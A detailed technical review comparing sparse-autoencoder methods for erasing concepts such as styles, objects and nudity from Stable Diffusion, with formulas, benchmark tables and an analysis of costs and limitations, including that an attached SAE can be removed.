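Eval-Learn, a toolkit for testing erasers, includes a simplified version of Cywiński and Deja's method that leaves out the comparison with other pictures. For a new concept, it generates 20 images and selects the features with the highest average activation at step 10. Someone trying to erase horses could therefore end up suppressing features for the grass around them.

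Before ranking, Cywiński and Deja discard dead features and the 1% that activate most often. They then select the $\tau_c$ features with the highest scores. Most features score close to zero for any concept, and more score high in early steps than in late ones. They select features separately for each step, so SAeUron may suppress different features while the layout forms than while the details form.

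One feature per step is enough for styles, but objects need individual tuning. An earlier version of the paper used a percentile cut-off that selected 1.9 features per object on average. The published version sets the number directly, and for horses it is 25. Over 100 steps that makes up to 2,500 selections, though many are presumably the same feature at neighbouring steps. The pair count it as an advantage that a person can look at the features before suppressing them. This check is realistic with one feature per step, but for horses it would take hours.

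### Suppressing them during generation

At each step, the SAE encodes the activation vector $x$ at every position. If a selected feature is more active there than its average over the whole validation set $\mathcal{D}$, the eraser replaces its activation $f_i(x)$:

$$f_i(x) \leftarrow f_i(x) \times \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D}_c)$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is a negative factor that the experimenter chooses for the concept. All other activations stay the same. The decoder then rebuilds the vector, the eraser adds back the reconstruction error, and the result goes to the next block. The threshold leaves positions unchanged where the feature is only faintly active, which protects pictures that don't contain the concept.

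The full multiplier in this edit is $\gamma_c$ times the feature's average activation on concept prompts, but the settings listed in the paper are values of $\gamma_c$ alone. Cywiński and Deja describe the average as a normalisation, but they multiply by it, whereas normalising usually means dividing. Features that are typically strong on the concept are therefore scaled even more strongly.

The horse's-head feature is again the example, and the paper's factor for horses is $\gamma_c = -25$. At a position on the animal's head, the feature's activation is 2.0. Horses are one of 20 objects with equal numbers of prompts, so the feature's average over the whole validation set is $(0.30 + 19 \times 0.02)/20 = 0.034$. The activation is far above this threshold, so SAeUron edits it. The true multiplier is $-25 \times 0.30 = -7.5$, which makes the new activation $-15$. Since the feature direction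 has length 1, the edit moves the activation vector by 17, while setting the feature to zero would have moved it by 2.

Styles use $\gamma_c = -1$. Suppose that a cartoon feature averages 0.9 on cartoon prompts, and that its activation at some position is 1.5.

| | Horse's-head feature | Cartoon feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen factor $\gamma_c$ | −25 | −1 |
| Average on concept prompts | 0.30 | 0.90 |
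| True multiplier | −7.5 | −0.9 |
| Activation before | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Activation after | −15 | −1.35 |
| Distance the vector moves | 17 | 2.85 |
| Distance if set to zero | 2 | 1.5 |

In the notation of Surkov and colleagues, where $\beta = -1$ ablates a feature, the cartoon edit has $\beta = -1.9$ and the horse edit has $\beta = -8.5$. The horse edit also uses up to 25 features. If four of them are active at this position, with the same numbers and directions at right angles to each other, the vector moves by 34.

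(The paper's pseudocode writes the reconstruction error as the difference between two lists of feature activations. Such a list has 20,480 entries and can't be added to a vector of 1,280. The text and the rest of the method only make sense if the error is the part of the original activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct.)

### Why objects need a harder push

The published factors for objects range from −5 to −30, and there is good evidence that nothing gentler would do. Cywiński and Deja tried seven factors and eight numbers of features on cats, dogs and towers. Some of the average unlearning accuracies, in percent, were:

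| Features per step | $\gamma_c = 0$ | −5 | −10 | −15 | −20 | −25 | −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 22.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 51.7 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 78.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 80.0 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

Setting the factor to zero, which is plain ablation, removes almost nothing. Even with 30 features set to zero, the classifier still recognises the animal or the tower in more than 92% of the pictures.

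Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) had already seen the same thing in two small Gemma language models. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, they found that setting biology features to zero was ineffective and that only negative scaling made the models fail the questions they were supposed to fail.

Part of the gap between objects and styles comes from how the multiplier is calculated. As written, the formula averages a feature over every position in the image. A horse fills only part of the image, so the background lowers a horse feature's average, while a style usually covers the whole image. In the worked example, the chosen factors differ 25-fold, but the true multipliers differ only about eightfold.

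The rest is probably due to the other routes by which an object reaches the image. Objects stayed visible when the pair removed the whole of up.1.1, so zeroing a few features there would be unlikely to achieve more. The prompt still contains "horse", and the later cross-attention blocks process it again. Ablation removes only one contribution to the horse, whereas a large negative activation can also counteract the others. Removing up.1.2 eliminated the style almost entirely, so a style eraser has much less to counteract, and one feature with a factor of −1 is enough.

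An object may also be spread over more features than the eraser selects. If the eraser suppresses an animal's ears and head, the legs may remain. Any trace of the animal in the reconstruction error also remains, because the error is added back unchanged. The table is consistent with this, since using more features can partly compensate for a smaller factor. Thirty features at −5 do about as well as 15 at −15.

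Classifier-free guidance may add to the problem. The unconditional pass doesn't read the prompt, but it works on the same partly denoised image, so horse features can be active there too. When they are, SAeUron pushes both predictions in a similar direction, which weakened Surkov and colleagues' edits in SDXL. The Eval-Learn version of SAeUron edits only the conditional pass, and its default factor is still −20. But it also selects features differently, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the choice of pass matters.

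Stronger suppression doesn't always improve unlearning, however. With 15 features, unlearning accuracy falls from 94.3% at a multiplier of −25 to 78.3% at −30. Many results in the full grid are near either 73% or 95%, as one would expect if two of the three objects were easy to remove and the third was harder, but we can't tell from the averages which object that would be. The drop at −30 may come from the classifier's guesses on badly distorted images.

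Cywiński and Deja conclude that the method is robust to both settings except at extreme values. That seems generous, since changing the factor by five can shift the result by 15 to 20 points. They search for the best two settings for each object on the validation set, which isn't necessary for styles. *SAEmnesia*, a later method that trains one feature per concept, reports cutting this search by 96.67% compared with the leading earlier SAE eraser.

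Strong suppression also makes other content harder for the classifier to recognise. With 15 features, the share of other objects it still recognises falls from 98.9% at a factor of zero to 93.2% at −30, and the share of styles falls from 99.0% to 91.7%. These scores are a poor measure of how the images look. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano et al., 2026) examines the damage that suppression can do to an image.

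### Whether the features mean what they seem to

All of this depends on the selected features being related to horses or cartoons, rather than scoring well by chance. Cywiński and Deja offer several kinds of evidence that they are.

The pair first checked whether the features alone were enough to recognise the object in a picture. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares the feature activations of a new picture with those of labelled ones and takes the most common label among the five closest. They gave it only 40 features, the two highest-scoring for each of the 20 objects, and took the activations from the unconditional pass so that the classifier couldn't rely on the prompt. It was highly accurate for most denoising steps. For styles, one feature per style worked about as well as the whole dictionary, and accuracy began to climb around the 30th step, later than for objects.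 This agrees with the usual order of generation, in which style comes after content.

The test makes the selected features look slightly better than they are, because it uses the same validation images that determined their scores. Forty features chosen at random also did far better than chance. Information about the object is evidently spread across the dictionary, so a feature can help to recognise horses without being specific to them. This spread may also explain why suppressing a few features leaves so much of an object in place.

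Heatmaps show more directly what the selected features respond to. Cywiński and Deja coloured each part of a picture by how active the features were there. Features for the Bricks style were active on the brick patterns and inactive elsewhere, and features for butterflies were active on the butterfly whatever the style. For dogs, many of the top features covered a recognisable part of the animal, such as the ears or the paws. One group of features was active mainly in the early steps and another in the middle and late steps. Cywiński and Deja admit that they can't yet say in detail what the early features represent. This gap matters because people are supposed to be able to inspect how SAeUron works, and the early steps determine where objects go.

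They also had GPT-4o describe the features. It was given five pictures and copies marking where the feature was active, and wrote a sentence about what the marked areas had in common. For rabbits it mentioned faces and ears, for trees the branching tops, and for waterfalls the vertical flow of white water. The descriptions are plausible, but GPT-4o was shown the whole rabbit in every picture and was unlikely to describe anything else. Surkov and colleagues had gone further by testing their captions on newly generated pictures.

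The strongest evidence comes from adding features, because it shows that they affect the picture and don't merely accompany the concept. Cywiński and Deja ran the model on an empty prompt and, at every step, added the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of a style's top features to the activation vector $x$ at every position:

$$x' = x + g\sum_{i} m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the feature's average activation at that step on prompts with the style, and $g$ is a positive factor that sets the strength. The images took on the chosen style, although no prompt specified it. The published results are example images and cover only styles. Objects would have been a more interesting test because they are much harder to remove.

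Inspecting features can also explain SAeUron's failures. Erasing dogs makes pictures of cats worse, and vice versa. During the first ten steps, feature 17704 is selected for both animals, and its heatmaps show that it is active on the heads of both. After those steps the two selections no longer overlap, and the features for one animal are barely active on the other. This is a good argument for the method, because nobody could trace the damage from most fine-tuned erasers to anything so specific.

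The scoring formula makes this kind of mistake likely. Suppose a feature for the heads of pets averages 0.30 on dogs, 0.30 on cats and nothing on the other 18 objects. Its average over all prompts without dogs is then $0.30/19$, or about 0.016, because cats are only one of the 19 remaining objects. With the same totals of 20 as before, its score for dogs is 0.0142, slightly higher than the horse's-head feature scored for horses. A feature shared by two animals can therefore look as specific as one that belongs to a single animal. Comparing the target with its closest relative, as well as with the average of everything else, would show that the feature is shared before anyone suppressed it.

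## 2025: SAeUron measured against fine-tuned erasers

SAeUron has the highest average score on UnlearnCanvas of the erasers that Cywiński and Deja compare, and it leaves very little detectable nudity on I2P. Its lead on UnlearnCanvas comes entirely from styles. On objects, SalUn, a fine-tuned eraser from 2024, beats it on all three scores.

### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

The table gives the results in percent. The ICML row comes from the published version of SAeUron, the January row comes from the first preprint, and the last column is the mean of the six scores. EDiff is another fine-tuned eraser.

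| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron (ICML) | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 94.03 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 92.43 |
| SAeUron (January) | 96.76 | 98.70 | 98.10 | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 90.77 |
| EDiff | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 | 82.41 |
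| CA | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 | 78.05 |
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 77.61 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 62.44 |

Cywiński and Deja copied the other methods' scores from the benchmark paper by Zhang and colleagues instead of running those methods themselves. This saves a lot of computing and prevents anyone from handicapping a rival with bad settings, but it also means that the methods were set up differently. For every object, SAeUron uses two settings that its developers tuned on validation data, while the other methods use the settings that the benchmark's developers gave them in 2024.

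ESD and UCE remove a target style slightly more often than SAeUron, but ESD also loses about a fifth of the other styles, and after a UCE edit the classifier misses more than half of the objects. SAeUron preserves almost all of both. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), from an outside group, comes close to the published figures, reporting 96.30, 98.86 and 97.40 for SAeUron on styles and 77.35, 95.68 and 95.20 on objects. The paper also tests whether more training helps SAeUron. Doubling the number of passes through the data for styles made almost no difference, and eight times as many for objects made all three scores slightly worse.

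For objects, the classifier still recognises the target in about 21% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 13% for SalUn and 8% for ESD. But ESD also damages much else in the pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier mostly labelled ESD's pictures "sea" or "trees", because they no longer contained an identifiable object and their textures resembled waves or foliage. SalUn trains the model to draw another concept in place of the target, so its pictures still have recognisable contours and keep their style better. All of these outcomes count equally towards UA.

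FID adds little to the ranking. In the January table, SAeUron scores 61.43, compared with 61.05 for SalUn and 65.55 for ESD. CA has the best FID, 54.21, but is one of the weakest at removing concepts. UCE is far behind at 182.01. None of these numbers measures artifacts that leave a picture recognisable but ugly, which Cassano and colleagues later examined.

### Removal against selectivity

In the January preprint, SAeUron removed target objects more often than in the ICML version, but the classifier recognised the style in only 76.78% of the resulting pictures. On the mean of all six scores, the preprint version would have come second to SalUn. In the ICML version, the object removal score fell by 5.4 points, but scores rose by 5.4 points on other objects and 18.8 on styles, which moved SAeUron into first place.

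Their grid of settings for cats, dogs and towers shows how this kind of trade works. At a factor of −20:

| Features per step | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| 30 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 93.4 |

Suppressing more features raises removal by 36 points but lowers IRA, the accuracy on other objects, by 5.6 points. Even a small drop in IRA can be serious because it averages over 19 objects. Each is worth 5.3 points, so a loss of 5.6 is about what we'd see if every erasure also wiped out one other object completely.

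Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole change since January, though. CRA stays at or above 91% across the grid, so no choice of the two settings there would reproduce a figure like 76.78% for these three objects. Weaker suppression doesn't explain it either, since the January factors for the 20 objects average about −12.5, while *SAEmnesia* gives SAeUron's average as −21.25. Another possible cause is the filter that discards the 1% of features that activate most often. The January description of the selection rule doesn't mention this filter, and suppressing a feature that is active in most pictures could easily damage their style.

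SAeUron has no single set of object scores. Cassano and colleagues list it at 87.16, 85.57 and 74.14, which is much closer to the January balance than to the published one. A later eraser can look better or worse than SAeUron depending on which figures its developers cite. The mean of six scores also counts a point of removal the same as a point of retention. A company under a court order to stop drawing a character would value removal more, and might prefer the January settings.

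### What the object average hides

The 78.82% is an average over 20 objects, and the results vary widely between them. Cywiński and Deja publish a grid of the classifier's accuracy on every object after each removal, which is more informative than their main table.

SAeUron erases fifteen of the objects almost completely, with an average UA of about 94%. The other five lower the overall average. After SAeUron tries to remove them, the classifier still recognises towers in 50.0% of pictures, butterflies in 53.4%, trees in 67.2%, statues in 73.0% and humans in 91.4%. Erasing "human" has almost no effect, since the classifier recognises people in about 95% of pictures after most other erasures. Erasing towers reduces the recognition of people more, to 71.8%.

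Cywiński and Deja say that complicated classes such as humans are harder to remove. This is plausible, because people in pictures vary in pose, clothing and size, and there may be no small set of features that covers them all. It's also possible that stronger settings removed humans but did too much damage elsewhere, so the tuning settled on a weak one. The published grid doesn't show which explanation is right.

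The damage to other objects is just as uneven. It falls almost entirely on a few animals:

| Object removed | Target still recognised | Other animals still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6% | dogs 0.0%, rabbits 3.0% |
| Dogs | 0.0% | cats 4.2%, rabbits 92.8% |
| Rabbits | 0.2% | cats 0.0%, fishes 12.6%, frogs 51.0% |
| Fishes | 2.6% | rabbits 4.6%, frogs 10.6% |
| Frogs | 0.0% | fishes 48.8%, rabbits 54.6% |

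When asked to remove cats, SAeUron also removes all dogs and nearly all rabbits. The IRA for that erasure is still 87.5% because the other 17 objects are mostly preserved. Cywiński and Deja describe the loss of dogs and rabbits as a negative effect on similar classes, which understates the problem. They also note that other erasers in the benchmark have the same trouble with cats and dogs.

Similarity can't fully explain the damage either. Cats and dogs share a head feature in the early steps, and removing it may be enough to ruin both animals, but fish and rabbits look little alike. The scoring rule may also select features that less similar objects share. Whether the fish and rabbit erasures have features in common is worth checking, and the method makes this possible.

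### Nudity

UnlearnCanvas is an artificial test with tidy labels. I2P is closer to the concerns of a company running an image service, and SAeUron does very well on it. The counts are NudeNet detections in the eight body-part categories described earlier. AdvUnlearn is a fine-tuned eraser that trains against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Detections | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 743 | 100% |
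| ESD-u | 123 | 16.6% |
| MACE | 111 | 14.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 28 | 3.8% |
| SAeUron | 18 | 2.4% |

The top two methods differ by ten detections (18 versus 28) in several thousand images, so I wouldn't read much into their order, but their lead over MACE and ESD-u is real.

Adding the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" helped the SAE learn nudity features. Cywiński and Deja selected these features using the same importance score they used to select features for a horse.

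Two blunt phrases are enough for SAeUron to remove nudity across thousands of prompts, most of which don't mention it. This makes sense because SAeUron responds to activations in the half-finished image, whether or not the prompt asked for a naked body. ESD-x depends much more on the prompt's wording. Relying on activations probably also helps SAeUron against attacks, where it also does well on nudity.

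SAeUron appears to have a modest effect on ordinary pictures. On everyday captions, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIPScore of 31.34 and an FID of 14.04. When Cywiński and Deja used SAeUron to target I2P's broader categories, such as hate and violence, the scores were 30.45 and 15.08. ESD-x has 30.69 and 14.41, and UCE has 30.85 and 14.07. SAeUron is slightly worse than both on these measures, but all three are close to the unmodified model.

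### Many styles at once, and styles the SAE never saw

Fine-tuned erasers have particular trouble with successive requests. Each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have already changed, and the damage builds up. Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another and found that retention generally got worse with each request and sometimes collapsed, as when UCE's average retention fell from 81.42% to 29.38% at the second style. They also saw a rebound, in which a later request partly restored a style that an earlier one had removed.

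Cywiński and Deja repeated the test with the same six styles in the same order: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. SAeUron maintained a high removal rate throughout and preserved the remaining concepts much better than the competing methods did. Each new request only adds entries to SAeUron's list of features to suppress and leaves the model and the SAE unchanged. Six requests in a row therefore give the same result as one request for six styles, and there are no weight edits for a later request to undo.

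SAeUron also reports success in removing 49 of the 50 styles at once. With one feature per style, this suppresses at most 49 of 20,480 features at any step. The result is impressive, but it is a weak test of selectivity because the in-domain retention score is measured on only the one remaining style.

The published tests of removing several concepts at once cover only styles, where one feature is enough to remove a style and side effects are rare. Objects would be a harder test. If the side effects in the animal table add up, removing just cats and fishes would also remove dogs, rabbits and frogs.

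Scaling also raises the question of how SAeUron handles concepts that weren't in the SAE's training data. Cywiński and Deja present the 51% removal rate for unseen styles as evidence that SAEs generalise. The result partly supports this, because a dictionary with no relevant features would have removed almost nothing. But it is too unreliable for anyone who has to honour a takedown request, since removal fails about half the time and also damages other styles. The damage probably occurs because the scoring rule must always select something. If the SAE has no feature for the requested style, the top-ranked feature may belong to a similar style that was supposed to stay.

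Objects in the pictures were hardly affected, with a CRA of 98.36% for unseen styles and 98.48% for seen ones. (The table in the January preprint also has a row for all 50 styles together, with a CRA of 80.74%. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

### What it costs

Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron needs less GPU memory than any of the other methods and very little storage. They took these two columns for the other methods from the benchmark paper but left out the column next to them, which gives the running time. With it restored, and with the SAE training times from their own appendix, the comparison looks like this:

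| Method | Time | GPU memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 28 hours once for all objects, 59 hours once for all styles | 2.8 GB | 0.2 GB |
| UCE | 7 minutes per concept | 5.1 GB | 1.7 GB |
| SalUn | 11 minutes per concept | 30.8 GB | 4.0 GB |
| CA | 12 minutes per concept | 10.1 GB | 4.2 GB |
| ESD | 1 hour 43 minutes per concept | 17.8 GB | 4.3 GB |

The argument for SAeUron is that one SAE serves many concepts, while fine-tuning must be repeated for each. Whether this saves time depends on the fine-tuning method. ESD would need about 34 hours for all 20 objects and 86 hours for all 50 styles. Training the SAEs takes less time than that, but the saving begins only after about 17 objects or 35 styles. SalUn would need under 4 hours for the objects and a little over 9 for the styles, so SAeUron is slower even across the whole benchmark. The timings probably come from different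 hardware, so the ratios are rough, but the gap between SAeUron and SalUn is too large for that to matter much.

The 28 and 59 hours also exclude generating the training images, scoring the features for each concept and, for objects, searching for good settings. The training set has 81,600 prompts, and each image yields 50 grids of 256 vectors with 1,280 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the activations for one block take up about 2.7 terabytes. The 0.2 GB in the table covers only a single finished SAE. Cywiński and Deja list activation storage as a limitation.

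An SAE trained on less data may be enough. In an appendix to the ICML version, SAeUron trains on activations from only 100 to 1,000 images and still removes styles well. This takes less total time than most of the fine-tuned methods according to the graph's caption, or all of them according to the text. If the result also holds for objects, it would considerably weaken the objection about training time.

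SAeUron has a clear advantage in storage. SalUn produces a new 4 GB model for every concept, so separate models for the benchmark's 70 concepts would take up 280 GB. SAeUron's two SAEs take up less than half a gigabyte together, and a service can choose which concepts to block for each request. However, SAeUron makes every image slightly slower to generate, while a fine-tuned model runs at its original speed. The ICML version reports an overhead of 1.92%, down from 10% in the January preprint.

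### Abstract concepts

SAeUron fails on hate, which, unlike nudity, has no consistent look. Cywiński and Deja tested the I2P categories other than nudity with Q16, a classifier that flags inappropriate images. The table gives the percentage of images it flagged.

| Category | Unmodified | SAeUron | UCE | ESD-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 45.4 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 40.7 | 29.5 | 24.0 |
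| Violence | 46.3 | 46.9 | 34.1 | 35.1 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 41.6 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Overall | 46.9 | 44.6 | 33.5 | 31.1 |

In three of the six categories, the model with SAeUron produces inappropriate images slightly more often than the model without it. Cywiński and Deja attribute this to the SAE's training data. The SAE learns from activations at single positions in the image, so its features match visual parts such as cat ears or whiskers. Cywiński and Deja think the method can still remove something concrete like blood, but harassment doesn't correspond to any single patch of an image.

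UCE and ESD-x also do poorly here, but noticeably better than SAeUron. Both work from the concept's name, and a text encoder has some representation of "hate" even if the image grid has none. This suggests that the problem is where SAeUron searches for the concept, not the suppression of SAE features itself.

### A block that anyone can take out

The last limitation is that the SAE is an add-on, like the image filter in the first Stable Diffusion release. Anyone who has the files can delete it and get back the original model with all its abilities.

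A user who has the weights of a fine-tuned eraser can also undo the erasure by fine-tuning the concept back in, but that takes data, computing time and some skill, while removing the SAE takes a few seconds. Publishing a model with SAeUron attached would therefore not stop a user who wants the erased content. It might even help them, because an SAE with known nudity features can amplify nudity as easily as suppress it, by changing the sign of the factor. Cywiński and Deja warn of this kind of misuse in their impact statement.

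The same property is convenient for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, because the company can lift a block when an artist grants a licence, or correct a bad choice of features, without retraining anything. Developers who want to release the weights need the erasure built into them, and SAE features can help with this too. *PEAK* (2026) uses the features only to guide fine-tuning, so the finished model runs without an SAE.

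## 2025: sparse autoencoders on the text encoder

SAeUron works inside the denoiser and leaves the prompt unchanged. Three papers from 2025 instead attach the SAE to the text encoder, to remove the concept from the prompt's vectors before the denoiser receives them. They differ mainly in how much of the prompt they change. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) subtracts every feature that a description of the concept activates. *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) subtracts one feature. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reverses a chosen set of features, but only in prompts that seem to contain a target concept.

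### One edit per prompt

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, which splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a vector of 768 numbers for each token through 12 transformer blocks. The blocks mix information between tokens, so by the later blocks, the vector for "woman" in "a naked woman" also contains some information from "naked".

All three groups put their main SAE after one of the later blocks, so the remaining blocks process the edited vectors. Kim and Ghadiyaram use the tenth block for nudity and violence, and He and colleagues use the ninth. Tian and colleagues write "8th", but they name the block layers.8, and the model numbers its blocks from zero, so it is probably the ninth as well.

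Applying an SAE to the text encoder takes little compute. The SAE runs once per prompt, on 77 vectors, while SAeUron's has to process 51,200 for a 100-step image. For 1,000 prompts, Tian and colleagues' SAE takes about 5 seconds, or 0.22% of the time it takes to generate the images. Training for celebrities and artists together takes 56 minutes on one H100 graphics card. Researchers also don't have to select separate features for each denoising step, because the text encoder has no denoising steps.

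Another advantage is that classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of an edit to the user's prompt, because the edit changes only the conditional prediction. This holds as long as the empty prompt is not edited too.

Kim and Ghadiyaram add that many image generators use the same few text encoders. An SAE trained on one encoder could therefore work for several models, whereas SAeUron needs a new SAE for each denoiser.

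### Subtracting a description of the concept

Kim and Ghadiyaram use a k-sparse autoencoder, which is another name for the TopK design described earlier. For nudity, it has 3,072 features, four times the length of the input vector, and keeps 32 of them active per token during training.

To remove a concept, they describe it in words. The description of nudity is a list of nine terms, beginning with "naked" and "nude" and ending with "buttocks". They run this list through the text encoder up to the tenth block, which gives vectors $x_C$, and encode those with the SAE. Then they add the decoded features to the vectors $x$ of the user's prompt:

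$$x_{steered} = x + W_{dec}\big(\lambda\,\mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

A negative $\lambda$ pushes the prompt away from the concept, and a positive one pushes it towards the concept. The added term doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so a request for a bowl of fruit gets the same subtraction as a request for a nude.

The strength is easy to set because there is only one number to choose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = -0.1$, 2.59% of the images from I2P prompts still contain nudity. The share falls steadily to 0.36% at $\lambda = -0.5$, the value used in the main test.

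According to an appendix, the method turns TopK off during steering because TopK discards information needed for both removal and image quality. The edit can then involve any feature with a positive encoder output, not just 32 per token. This makes it much harder to inspect what the method removes, even though such inspection is supposed to be a strength of SAEs.

It also raises the question of what the SAE contributes. If $e_C$ is the part of $x_C$ that the SAE fails to rebuild, then by definition

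$$W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ENC}(x_C) = x_C - b_{pre} - e_C$$

At $\lambda = -0.5$ the method therefore subtracts half of the description's text vectors, minus the SAE's offset and its reconstruction error. Kim and Ghadiyaram derive nearly the same expression and test three simpler edits: adding $\lambda x_C$ alone, correcting it for the offset, and correcting it for the error. In their example images, all three leave some nudity or damage the picture, and they conclude that a linear approximation can't replace the SAE. But they never apply both corrections together, which would reproduce their method exactly. The comparison suggests that the SAE produces a cleaner version of the concept's vector, but it provides little evidence about whether individual features matter.

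The results for nudity are very good. The table shows the share of I2P images in which NudeNet detects nudity, along with CLIPScore and FID on everyday COCO captions. TraSCE computes gradients during generation to steer it away from the concept, and RECE changes the weights with a closed-form solution. A negative prompt replaces the empty token in the unconditional pass with the unwanted words.

| Method | Images with nudity | CLIPScore | FID |
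|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 17.8% | 31.3 | 16.71 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 30.8 | 18.67 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 29.9 | 17.41 |
| RECE | 0.72% | 30.2 | 17.74 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 30.1 | 18.33 |
| UCE | 0.87% | 30.2 | 17.99 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 28.7 | 16.80 |
| ESD | 2.87% | 30.2 | 18.18 |

On 4,703 prompts, Concept Steerers' 0.36% is 17 images and TraSCE's 0.45% is 21, so the two are practically tied. Concept Steerers is much faster, at 3.16 seconds per image compared with 15.62 for TraSCE, and takes only 0.14 seconds longer than the unmodified model. A negative prompt, which needs no SAE, reduces the count to about 35 images.

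Images made with Concept Steerers match their captions better than those from the other methods in the table, but their FID is the worst. In a user study, 22 volunteers compared safe images with and without the nudity edit. They preferred the edited image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

The main weakness of the test is that Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the same I2P prompts they tested it on, so its features may have overfit to them. Those prompts yield at most about 362,000 token vectors, and the reported training total is 400 million, so the SAE would have processed each vector more than a thousand times.

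Violence is harder to remove. Kim and Ghadiyaram describe it as "violence, blood", raise the strength to −0.7 and test on 750 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The Q16 classifier still flags 43.73% of the images. An older method, SLD-Max, does slightly better but damages everyday pictures far more, with an FID of 28.75. With the SAE on the eighth block instead of the tenth, Q16 flags 83.86%.

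For photographic styles, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a larger SAE with 49,152 features on about 4,000 prompts that ChatGPT wrote for 40 styles. With "minimalist" as the description, raising $\lambda$ towards 1 empties the scene and lowering it towards −1 adds detail. The same method works on SDXL Turbo, where "winter" strips the leaves from a tree, and on FLUX, where it removes nudity. The evidence for styles, and for all of FLUX, consists of example images, which can't be compared with SAeUron's style scores. They acknowledge that strong settings can also change other things. In the winter picture, the design of the bench under the tree also changes.

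### Choosing a single feature

He et al., from Alibaba, argue that subtracting everything related to a concept is imprecise. They also train an SAE with 3,072 features on Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, but pick out the feature most specific to the target concept.

For this they use pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote 100 pairs for each concept, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". For every feature $i$, they count the token positions where it is active, $f_i$, and multiply the count by its average activation over all $N$ positions:

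$$s_i = f_i \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_{norm}[i,j]$$

$Z_{norm}$ contains the activations after scaling to unit length. A feature qualifies only if it scores above zero on the prompts with the concept and exactly zero on the prompts without it. Features 1191 and 2187, for example, are excluded because they are active on both prompts in the nudity pairs. Feature 2755 has the highest score of those that qualify and is the "single neuron" of the title.

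Testing features on paired prompts is stricter than Cywiński and Deja's comparison with an average of other pictures, because a single activation on the prompt without the concept disqualifies a feature. But the test protects only what appears in the pairs, and some pairs are poor. One changes "a vintage shotgun leaning against barn wood" to "a vintage leaning against barn wood", which leaves no object to compare the gun with.

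The edit resembles the one in Concept Steerers. He and colleagues take the feature's activation on a word list for the concept, multiply it by a strength $\lambda$ (0.8 for nudity) and subtract that amount of the feature direction from the prompt's vector. The amount again doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so if the feature is inactive in that prompt, the subtraction makes the vector's component along the feature direction negative.

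Subtracting this one feature reduces NudeNet's detections on I2P from 646 to 25, compared with 34 for DuMo, the best competing method, and 66 for RECE. Subtracting the top 20 features lowers the count to 17 but raises the FID from 15.85 to 16.64, so the other 19 features add little. The dictionary's small size probably helps. It has only 3,072 features for all of language, so one feature may have to cover everything related to nudity, which a larger dictionary might divide among several.

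Violence is again hard to remove. At a strength of 1.2, the share of images that Q16 flags falls from 40.1% to 17.7%, but ESD lowers it to 16.7% and RECE to 14.2%. The paper has only example images for guns and knives. Its SAE's training data also included I2P, so the nudity and violence results have the same weakness as Kim and Ghadiyaram's.

### Sparing shared features

Tian and colleagues address the problem that a target concept can share features with an ordinary one. "Nudity" and "person" both involve the human body, so suppressing the body features would harm pictures of clothed people. Their method, Interpret-then-Deactivate, removes shared features from the list of features to suppress before editing.

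1. They run the target's name through the text encoder and the SAE. If the name has several tokens, each feature gets its highest activation over them, and the top $K_{sel}$ features form the set $F_C$.
2. They do the same for a retain set of ordinary concepts. For celebrities it consists of 100 other celebrities and 1,000 COCO captions.
3. They delete from the target's set every feature that also appears in the set of any retained concept $C_r$:

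$$\hat F_C = F_C \setminus \bigcup_{C_r} F_{C_r}$$

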